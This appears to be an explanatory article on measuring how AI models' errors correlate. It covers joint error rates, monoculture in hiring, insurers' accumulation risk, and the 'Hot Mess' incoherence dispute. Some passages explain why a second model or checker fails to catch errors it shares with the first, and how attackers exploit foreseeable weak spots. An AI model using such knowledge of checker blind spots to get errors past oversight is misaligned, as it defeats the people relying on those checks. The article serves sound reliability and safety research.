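# Measuring how AI model errors are correlated, not only how often they occur

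## What an accuracy score leaves out

Two AI models have correlated errors when they tend to get the same questions wrong. Researchers measure this alongside accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, because equally accurate models can make very different mistakes. They also measure it because a second model is a poor check on the first if both fail on the same questions. The same research looks at how a single model's mistakes are spread across subjects. Some models make nearly all their mistakes in one subject, while others make them in every subject.

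Much of the evidence comes from language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to compare models. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, in which the model picks one of several answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators from a network of nine countries and the European Union, gives roughly this definition. A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, so evaluators can put the same thousands of questions to dozens of models with little effort.

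### The error table

Most of what follows starts from an error table. It has one row per question and one column per model, and each cell marks that model's answer as right or wrong. A small invented one, with six questions and three models, looks like this:

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | 2 |
| 2 | right | right | right | 0 |
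| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | 2 |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | 1 |
| 5 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | 1 |
| **Errors** | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

The sum of each column is the number of questions that model missed. Dividing it by the number of rows gives the model's error rate, here one third, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Accuracy doesn't depend on which questions a model missed, so shuffling the cells within each column would leave every model's accuracy unchanged.

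Yet models 1 and 2 get exactly the same questions wrong, and model 3 gets only other questions wrong. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, someone who trusted models 1 and 2 whenever they agreed would never catch a mistake. With models 1 and 3, every mistake would show up as a disagreement.

The row totals are also useful. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses a real table from SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. The table covers 134 submitted systems and the 468 tasks that some but not all of them solved. The paper counts how many systems solved each task. This count is a simple guide to item difficulty, meaning how likely models in general are to miss a question.

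Running a benchmark on several models produces an error table, but few people publish it. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), evaluators routinely discard the results for individual questions once they have the overall scores. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Even this table has large gaps, because each dataset has responses from only 11 to 252 of the models.

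An overall score can also stay almost the same while results on individual questions change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the overall score changed by a median of 0.68 percentage points, while the average absolute change on individual questions had a median of 6.78 points. The overall scores changed little because gains on some questions mostly cancelled losses on others. An evaluator who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the extra text made hardly any difference. The 32 comparisons share questions and closely related models, so they count as one dataset, not 32 separate confirmations.

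### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 questions, 200 in each of ten topics, and two systems, A and B, each miss 100 of them. Both have an error rate of 5%, but System A makes 80 of its errors in one topic and 20 in the other nine, while System B makes ten in each topic.

Suppose the operator knows about A's weak topic and sends those 200 questions, a tenth of the total, to a person. A is then wrong on 20 of the remaining 1,800 questions, or 1.1%. If the operator uses B and sends that topic or any other to a person, B is wrong on 90 of the remaining 1,800, which is still 5%.

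This does not make A the better system in general. If the operator does not know about the weak topic and users often ask about it, A is much worse, because it misses 80 of the 200 questions there, or 40%. If half of all questions came from that topic and half from the other nine, A's error rate would be about 21%, while B's would stay at 5%. A's benchmark figure of 5% therefore depends heavily on the mix of topics that the benchmark's designers chose.

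Real models can resemble A. *BoardSafety* (2026) tests whether language models can judge the safe use of development boards, the small circuit boards on which engineers try out electronics. One model, Gemma-3-12B, scored 69.13% overall. It was right on 86% of the cases that stayed within the board's specifications and 77% of those that violated them, but on only 63% of cases near a limit. It was right on just 8 of the 41 cases (19.5%) whose descriptions left out information needed to judge safety. Forty-one cases is a small sample, but the gap between 19.5% and 86% is far too wide to be luck. None of the other five models did better on these underspecified cases, which made up 26 of the 27 scenarios that all six models got wrong.

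Errors that gather in one place can do more damage than a larger number of scattered ones. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, show this with a simulation in which a researcher uses an AI model to search 10,000 patient records for a side effect of a new drug. They set the true effect of the drug to 1.0 (a coefficient in a logistic regression) and compared three imaginary models:

| Simulated model | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
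|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of real cases among patients on the drug, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of real cases among patients on the drug, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate model gives the estimate closest to the truth. The second and third models have almost the same accuracy, but the second makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the third makes it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose these error patterns by hand, so the simulation shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do.

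Errors can differ, then, in four respects that an accuracy score does not register.

- Errors are foreseeable if someone can tell, before asking, which questions the model will probably miss.
- Errors are clustered by topic if the model makes most of them in a few subjects, as system A does.
- Confidence reveals errors if the model reports lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.
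- A model shares its errors with others if other models, or people, miss the same questions.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues discuss AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. They point out that an agent that always fails on the same few tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random, but its failures are much easier for an operator to plan around. They add that standard benchmarks do not report whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to fail.

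Interest in shared errors is older than language models. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared image-recognition networks with people, picture by picture, in *Beyond accuracy*, because two systems may reach similar accuracy by very different strategies. They credit the idea to David Green, who worked on psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli. Green wanted theories to predict a person's response to each stimulus, and expected accuracy to become a poor measure of models of perception once they were advanced enough.

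### How often two models are wrong together

The basic quantity for a pair of models is the joint error rate, the share of questions that both get wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. The two models' accuracies alone do not determine this rate.

Yang and Wang found that models of comparable accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models with an accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they do not translate directly into joint error rates. The most that two models can disagree also shrinks as they improve, because two models that each miss 5% of the questions can give different answers on at most 10%.

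The joint error rate can be calculated from the two models' error rates and their error correlation. Let $E_1$ be 1 if model 1 gets a question wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let $E_2$ be the same for model 2. The average of $E_1$ over all questions is the error rate $p_1$, and the variance of $E_1$ is $p_1(1-p_1)$ because $E_1^2 = E_1$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate, $J$. The covariance of $E_1$ and $E_2$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is $J - p_1p_2$.

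Error correlation, written $\rho$ (rho), is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which statisticians also call phi when both variables take only two values:

$$\rho = \frac{J - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Solving for $J$ gives

$$J = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that two models with independent errors would have by chance. The second is the overlap that correlation adds, or removes if $\rho$ is negative. In the six-question table, the error correlation is 1 for models 1 and 2 and −0.5 for models 1 and 3.

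Although the error rates do not settle $J$, they do confine it to a range, the Fréchet limits (after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet):

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(p_1,\,p_2)$$

The upper limit holds because the questions that both models miss cannot outnumber those that the more accurate model misses. The lower limit holds because the share of questions that at least one model misses, $p_1+p_2-J$, cannot be more than 1. Two models with error rates of 70% and 60% must therefore both miss at least 30% of the questions. When the two error rates total less than 100%, as they do for any pair of reasonably good models, the lower limit is zero.

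*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) illustrates the range with error rates of 10% and 5%, covering independent errors and complete overlap. The other rows come from the formula.

| Overlap | Error correlation | Joint error rate | Shared errors in 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.08 | 0% | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.5% | 10 |
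| Moderate correlation | 0.3 | about 2.5% | 49 |
| Complete | 0.69 | 5% | 100 |

If errors are independent, the less accurate model shares only 10 of the other model's 100 errors. At a correlation of 0.3, it shares about half of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.3 when they had 15 downloadable models judge whether statements were true. The average was about 0.25 for the models' answers and 0.28 for simple classifiers that took the models' internal activity as input. They computed these figures over false statements only, so every error was a false statement accepted as true. Other kinds of test may give different values.

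In the table, complete overlap gives an error correlation of 0.69, not 1, because one model makes twice as many errors as the other and half of its errors are not shared. Only models with equal error rates can reach 1. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore closer to the maximum for some pairs than for others. This is one reason researchers also use other overlap measures, such as the error consistency of Geirhos and colleagues.

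The same error correlation increases joint failures by a larger factor when models are more accurate. If two models each miss 30% of the questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both fail on 15.3% of the questions, which is 1.7 times the 9% expected if their errors were independent. If each misses only 1% and the correlation is still 0.3, both fail on about 0.31%, roughly 31 times the independent figure of 0.01%. Multiplying two small error rates can therefore greatly underestimate the risk that both models fail, even when the correlation looks modest.

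Making one model more accurate can increase the number of joint errors. By the formula, this happens when the covariance grows by more than $p_1$ times the fall in $p_2$. *SpecLook* (2026) reports a case with two models, the Scout and the Overseer, that answer questions about images. Across 6,294 questions, a shared view of the image lowered the Overseer's error rate from 18.7% to 15.5%. It also raised the error correlation between the two models from 0.43 to 0.54, and the joint error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points, or about 26 questions. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either model has it, would therefore have scored lower with the more accurate Overseer.

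## Why the pattern of errors matters for safety

An AI system's error does most harm when nobody notices it in time, or when it reaches many people at once. The argument for measuring the pattern of errors starts from this and has three premises:

1. The harm from an error depends on whether anyone catches it and on how many people it reaches at once.
2. People catch errors by keeping a model away from its weak areas, by stepping in when it is unsure, or by asking a second checker. Each method works only if the errors have the right pattern.
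3. Accuracy does not fix that pattern.

If the premises hold, an operator cannot predict from accuracy alone how much harm a system will do, and has to measure the pattern of errors as well. The comparison of systems A and B and the range of possible joint error rates establish the third premise. The other two are about how people use AI and are easier to dispute.

### Three ways to catch an error

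The operator removes 80 of System A's 100 errors by sending its weak topic to a person. Sending 200 random questions would remove only about ten. An operator who knows nothing about the topics could instead send the 200 answers in which the model reported the least confidence. This works just as well if those answers include 80 of the errors, but no better than random selection if the model is equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

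Another way to choose what the person sees is to add a second model and show the person every question on which the two disagree. An error can then get through only if both models are wrong. If the second model also has an error rate of 5%, it will be wrong on about five of the 100 questions the first model gets wrong when errors are independent, and about 34 when the error correlation is 0.3. These are upper limits, because two wrong models may give different answers, and the person would then see the question.

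A human checker can fail in the same way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it. No single part seems to have failed, but the technician has nothing to compare the procedure with. The paper also cites experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so engineers cannot simply multiply the agents' failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail at once.

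Besides catching errors, an operator can restrict what a system may do or make its actions easy to reverse. Both reduce harm whatever the pattern of errors, but someone still has to notice a mistake before they can reverse it.

### When many decision-makers use the same model

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a model can make decisions worse even without such a shock, and even if the shared model is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

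They imagine two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. There are three candidates, and only one is good. Each firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%, independently of the other firm's. The shared ranking is better, at 70%, 15% and 15%. The other two candidates appear in random order. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

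| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 44% | 40.5% |
| **Firm uses the shared ranking** | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm gains by switching to the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. So both switch, and each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate falls from 44% to 42.5%, which lowers the chance that one of them does from 88% to 85%. The loss comes from the second hire. When the first firm has passed over the good candidate, the second firm's own ranking would find them 70% of the time. The shared ranking finds them only half the time, because it has already ranked them too low.

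Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, such an algorithm exists however accurate the firms' own judgement is. One condition is that a firm hiring second does better when its competitor is less accurate, because that competitor leaves good candidates behind more often. The other is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. Under this condition, the firm hiring second prefers a new, independent ranking to an equally accurate one that its competitor has already used.

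The loss in the theorem need not be large. In the example, the shared ranking would be the better choice if it put the good candidate first more than 76% of the time. Raghavan has since become less concerned about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call the gap in the 2021 model modest and note that it appears only under particular conditions. They also cite a proof that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total quality of their hires is at least half the best possible. Losing half would be serious, but they expect a much smaller loss outside contrived cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

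### Who gets no interview

The average error rate across several decision-makers can look acceptable even when the same people get a bad result from all of them. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which this happens to particular individuals or groups, and test whether it increases when decision-makers share components. Sharing training data reliably increased it. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss much of the problem. Results were mixed for sharing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended heavily on how the developers adapted the model.

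Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models often share wrong answers on benchmarks. They also simulated how this could affect job applicants. They had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. In their simulated market, every firm advertises the same job and interviews the top quarter of applicants.

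If 20 firms each interview a random quarter of applicants, the chance that an applicant gets no interview is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, roughly the share expected if only five or six firms picked at random. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would get no interview.

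We can't tell from the simulation's 20% figure how much of the exclusion comes from shared mistakes. The 0.3% baseline assumes that firms pick at random, but competent firms would often reject the same people for good reason. Suppose 30% of applicants fit the job so poorly that each firm has only a 2% chance of interviewing them, while the rest have a chance of about 35%. Each firm still interviews a quarter of all applicants. Even if the firms decide independently once an applicant's fit is known, about 20% of applicants get no interview.

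Other results from Kim and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes do play a part. When the models' scores differed from human ratings of the same applications, they tended to differ in the same direction. The correlation between these differences was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Human ratings of résumés are partly a matter of taste, so this is better evidence of shared judgement than of shared error in the strict sense.

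### Whether monoculture hurts applicants

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also co-authored the hiring simulation, have argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. As Hedden and Raghavan explain the argument, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. A firm that loses its first choice to a competitor hires the runner-up, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. And if all firms rank people alike, a candidate who gets one offer gets offers from every firm and can take the job they like best.

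Kim and colleagues tested this in a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job. The applicants who found work did best, on average, at getting jobs they liked when all firms used the same language model. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work with a shared model, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

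Firms did worse when they all shared a single model. Of the markets that used language models, that one was the least likely to place the best applicants. Firms did best when they used recent models from different companies. These models made more correlated errors than a random selection of models, but each was more accurate, and in this case accuracy mattered more than diversity.

Peng and Garg's objection holds when people compete for a fixed number of places, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to unemployment. The objection does not apply to most safety problems. If a model wrongly classifies one patient's scan as healthy, no other patient gains a diagnosis, and a second hospital using the same model will probably repeat the mistake. Lending may fall in between. A lender that approves everyone above a fixed score has no fixed number of places, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that under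 a fixed threshold people have a better chance if decision-makers use different algorithms.

Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that sharing an algorithm can prevent people from discovering its mistakes. They simulated people who choose between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, an early run of bad luck could lead them all to avoid the better option. After 1,000 choices, a population with one shared record was more likely than a population split into separate groups to be wrong about which option was better. The same could happen in hiring, where a mistaken rejection comes to light only if another firm hires the applicant, so monoculture can make errors harder to catch as well as more widespread.

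Markets may undo some of this uniformity. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models make the choices. On the first day, the models' choices were as uniform as theory predicts, but whether they stayed that way depended on how the market handled prices, capacity and ratings. The paper also cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people learned to choose differently from one another when this was rewarded, while language models' choices remained as similar as before. Firms that hand such decisions to language models may therefore keep making similar choices even when it would be more profitable to diversify.

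### What insurers fear

Correlation between failures changes how likely they are to happen together, even though the expected number stays the same. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1% chance of an AI failure in a given year. The insurer should expect an average of one claim a year, however the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more claims in a year is less than one in ten million. If a single flaw causes them all, there is a 1% chance of 100 claims. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and an insurer that wrongly assumed independence would hold far too little money in reserve.

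In November 2026 several outlets reported that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen had warned about such losses. Levi (2026), *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки*, a report for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM, gave the strongest version of the warning, that losses from AI errors could exceed what the insurance market can bear. The study behind the warning, *The AI resilience challenge*, is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and did not model losses. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), it also did not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost.

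*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the study's useful distinction between concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many firms depend on one provider or model, so one breakdown stops them all. Correlation means that separate systems make similar mistakes because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. A firm can reduce concentration by buying from several suppliers, but this may do little to reduce correlation. Correlated errors are also harder to notice, because every system keeps running and the pattern may emerge only through complaints and lawsuits at different companies.

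Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) describes how researchers sort risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The first zone holds limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover, and the fourth holds systemic losses whose scale and causes nobody can determine in advance. The article notes that the scheme is purely conceptual and gives no probabilities of failure.

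The study's main historical example is the 2024 outage in which a faulty security update disabled about 8.5 million devices. The outage illustrates concentration rather than correlation, and it did not directly involve AI. Other insurance bodies share the general concern. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurers' research group, lists excessive maximum possible losses among the obstacles to insuring generative AI, and Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) warns of accumulation risk from reliance on a few cloud and AI providers.

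Zurich and St. Gallen suggest that rising premiums and new exclusions would be early signs that AI risks were becoming uninsurable. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. The worry about accumulated AI losses is sound in theory, but the November study doesn't estimate how large or likely those losses are.

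### Rare errors, severe errors and attackers

A low enough error rate limits joint errors by itself, because two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better model is wrong. Accuracy alone therefore solves the problem for tasks where one model is already good enough and its rare failures do not all happen together.

Many tasks need more reliability than one model can offer, so people add checkers. If two models are each wrong on one question in a thousand, they might both be wrong on one in a million, if their errors are independent, or on one in a thousand, if they fail on the same questions. An operator who can tolerate one undetected error in 100,000 cannot tell from the two accuracies whether the pair meets that limit. Even at that rate, a service that gives a billion answers a day gives 10,000 wrong ones. A low benchmark error rate, like System A's, also may not hold if the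 mix of topics changes.

Severity is a more serious difficulty. For each question $i$, let $e_i$ be the chance of an error, $u_i$ the chance that nobody catches it, and $s_i$ the damage it then does. The expected harm is

$$H = \sum_i e_i\,u_i\,s_i$$

The pattern of errors affects $u_i$, but $s_i$ can vary far more. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 99 cost $1 each and one costs $1,000. A checker that catches only the 99 cheap ones catches 99% of the errors but prevents only 9% of the damage. Pan and colleagues therefore want engineers to keep failures detectable, recoverable, and limited in severity, and benchmarks to report severity and worst cases instead of averages.

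Measures of error correlation ignore severity when they are calculated from a table that only marks answers right or wrong. Such a table counts a misplaced comma and a recommendation of a fatal dose as the same error. This is not a reason to prefer accuracy, which has the same limitation. Evaluators can correct much of the problem by weighting each question by the harm a wrong answer would do, then calculating the joint error rate from the weighted questions.

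Foreseeable errors help an operator plan, but they also help attackers who want the system to fail. An attacker who knew about System A's weak topic would succeed with 40% of the questions there, compared with 5% for System B. The operator can respond by blocking that topic, but has the advantage only if it finds the weakness and acts before an attacker does. Random errors give little protection either, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 45 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one works.

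This reply answers only part of the objection. A joint error rate describes how models perform on ordinary questions, but attackers can seek out unusual ones. If two models are both wrong on one question in 400, an attacker who finds such a question can use it repeatedly.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss a milder version of the problem, in which job applicants learn to raise their scores without becoming better candidates. When firms share a single algorithm, all applicants can study the same target. Using many algorithms does not remove the incentive, because an applicant can still focus on one firm's algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging the scores of many algorithms, so that fooling one gains little. Similarly, an attacker's trick that works on a shared model works on every firm that uses it. If the firms use models with different weaknesses, the attacker can still target the weakest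 firm, but may need a new trick for the next one.

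## Which errors of a single model can be foreseen

An operator can plan around a model's errors only by knowing something about them in advance. People who call errors predictable may mean any of three things. An error repeats if the model makes it every time it gets the same question. Errors cluster if their chance depends on the question's topic or type. An error is forecast if a person or program predicts it before the model answers.

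A model's errors can repeat, be concentrated in one area, or be known in advance, and each can happen without the others. Suppose a museum's chatbot learned a wrong date for one object in every gallery from a few inaccurate web pages. It gives every visitor the same wrong dates, so these errors repeat. But they are spread evenly across the galleries, and the staff don't know which dates to check.

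Now suppose the chatbot often makes mistakes when it converts old currencies into modern prices, each time on a different conversion. These errors cluster in one topic without any single error repeating, and nobody will forecast them unless someone has compared the chatbot's results by topic. Finally, suppose the server cuts answers short whenever too many people use the chatbot at once. This can spoil the answer to any question about any gallery, and the same question may get a full answer an hour later. Yet a program that monitors the server's load can forecast the error before the visitor has finished typing.

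### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any question each time. Asking each question once isn't enough to distinguish them. If the operator asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, the model with fixed errors is still wrong on 10% of the questions, while the model with random errors is wrong on $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3$, or 2.8%.

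Real models can vary much more than this. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) tested twelve models as tools for automating assessment, running each three times. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. The paper also cites a re-evaluation of leading models in which, in 83% of cases, a single run ranked at least one pair of models in a different order from the majority over three runs.

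In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error varies from run to run. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal.

They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far its individual answers scatter around that average. Together they make up the total error:

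$$\text{ERROR} = \text{BIAS}^2 + \text{VARIANCE}$$

The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance over all questions by the total error. It is 0 if the model always gives its average answer, so that every error repeats, and 1 if the errors are entirely inconsistent.

For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly on 70% of runs and gives the same wrong answer on the other 30%. If we write the correct answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), the average answer is (0.7, 0.3). With squared distances, the bias term is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. The variance is $0.7 \times 0.18 + 0.3 \times 0.98 = 0.42$, and the total error is $0.3 \times 2 = 0.60$. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 70%.

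Hägele and colleagues used this squared version as a check, but their main figures for multiple-choice questions use logarithms. Let $f$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers on one run, $c$ the correct answer, and $\bar f$ the average over runs. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log f(c)]}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\log \bar f(c)}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

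where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average $\bar f$ is a geometric mean, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. This choice of average later became a point of dispute.

The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (programming), and questions about safety-related behaviour. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. On every task, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took.

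Part of the reason could be that models reason longer about harder questions. So Hägele and colleagues also split the runs for each question at the median length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

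When o4-mini's answers on GPQA were averaged, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers and bias did not change, as statistical theory predicts. The researchers concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

### The dispute over incoherence

Within days, RobertM (2026) criticized that conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objecting that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. RobertM also argued that the experiments could not support conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results.

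Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If the bias term drops from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. One critic asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that this did seem a much better position to be in. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

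*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that incoherence groups together failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a hypothesis unrelated to the models tested, so they cannot establish what the models are like.

The most damaging criticism of the scaling results came from a re-measurement. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a flaw in how error-incoherence behaves when each run yields a single chosen answer. The geometric mean then puts nearly all its weight on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is correct, the bias term vanishes and the measure counts all the error as variance, however rare the errors are. The paper's approximate formulas give the following values for a question asked 30 times,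 with every wrong answer the same:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 100% |
| 16 | 14 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 0 | 30 | 0% |

A model that is right 29 times out of 30 gets the same error-incoherence score as one that is right 16 times. As models improve, the correct answer becomes their most common answer on more questions, and this alone raises error-incoherence. In the re-measurement, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. Four alternative measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family tested.

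This objection applies mainly to the claim about model size. It explains less of the result for longer reasoning on the same question, because accuracy was about equal in the two halves. Even so, an operator can learn less from the ratio than from two counts: how many questions the model gets wrong on every run, and how many it gets wrong on only some. Asking again can fix many of the errors that occur on only some runs, but it can't fix an error that occurs on every run and may make that wrong answer look more trustworthy.

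### Errors that cluster by topic

Finding clusters is easy when the questions already have topic labels, because the evaluator can calculate the error rate for each topic. System A's error rate is 40% in its weak topic and about 1.1% in the other nine.

The intraclass correlation, written $r$ here, turns such a list into one number. It is the share of the variance in right-or-wrong results that lies between topics. System A's overall error rate is 5%, so its total variance is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. The variance between topics is

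$$0.1 \times (0.40-0.05)^2 + 0.9 \times (0.011-0.05)^2 \approx 0.0136$$

Dividing the two gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.29. It is 0 for System B, which makes ten errors in every topic. The intraclass correlation can also be read as the correlation between the results of two questions from the same topic.

Clustering makes a benchmark score less certain, because questions that tend to go wrong together carry partly the same information. If a benchmark has $n$ questions in groups of $m$, the variance of the measured error rate $p$ is

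$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets accounts for the correlation between each question and the $m-1$ others in its group. Suppose a reading test has 400 passages with five questions each, and a model gets 10% of the 2,000 questions wrong. If the questions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. If the intraclass correlation within passages is 0.25, the bracket equals 2 and the margin grows to 1.9 points, the same as for a test of 1,000 independent questions.

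The effect is large when the groups are large. System A's ten topics have 200 questions each, so the bracket comes to about 58. Its 2,000 questions therefore tell us only about as much about how A would do on other topics like these as 34 independent questions would. The wider margin applies only if the ten topics represent a larger range of topics, so it doesn't apply to an operator who will use the model on exactly these ten in the same proportions.

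### Searching for unlabelled weak spots

The inputs a model tends to get wrong often share a feature that the benchmark doesn't label. For instance, a model might fail on questions that contain a double negative, while the benchmark sorts its questions only by school subject. Slice discovery is the search for such groups of inputs, called slices, where the error rate is high.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Edisa. A program first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for inputs with similar content. Edisa then groups the inputs using the embedding, the correct label and the distance between the model's output and that label, so inputs end up together if they resemble each other and the model does similarly badly on them. A person still has to work out what the inputs in a group have in common.

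Cui and colleagues used a language model for this last step. They showed it sets of hard and easy questions, asked it to explain the difference, and kept the explanations that best predicted difficulty on other questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, so the results concern weaknesses that many models share.

In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of the strongest explanations for why a question was hard was that the solver must work out a rate, ratio or percentage instead of just applying one. This described 9% of the questions in the test sample. On the study's difficulty scale, a model that solves 90% of the other questions would solve only about 54% of these. Another group, about 1% of the sample, was harder still, but only because the answer key was wrong. Some apparent weak spots in a model may therefore be faults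 in the benchmark.

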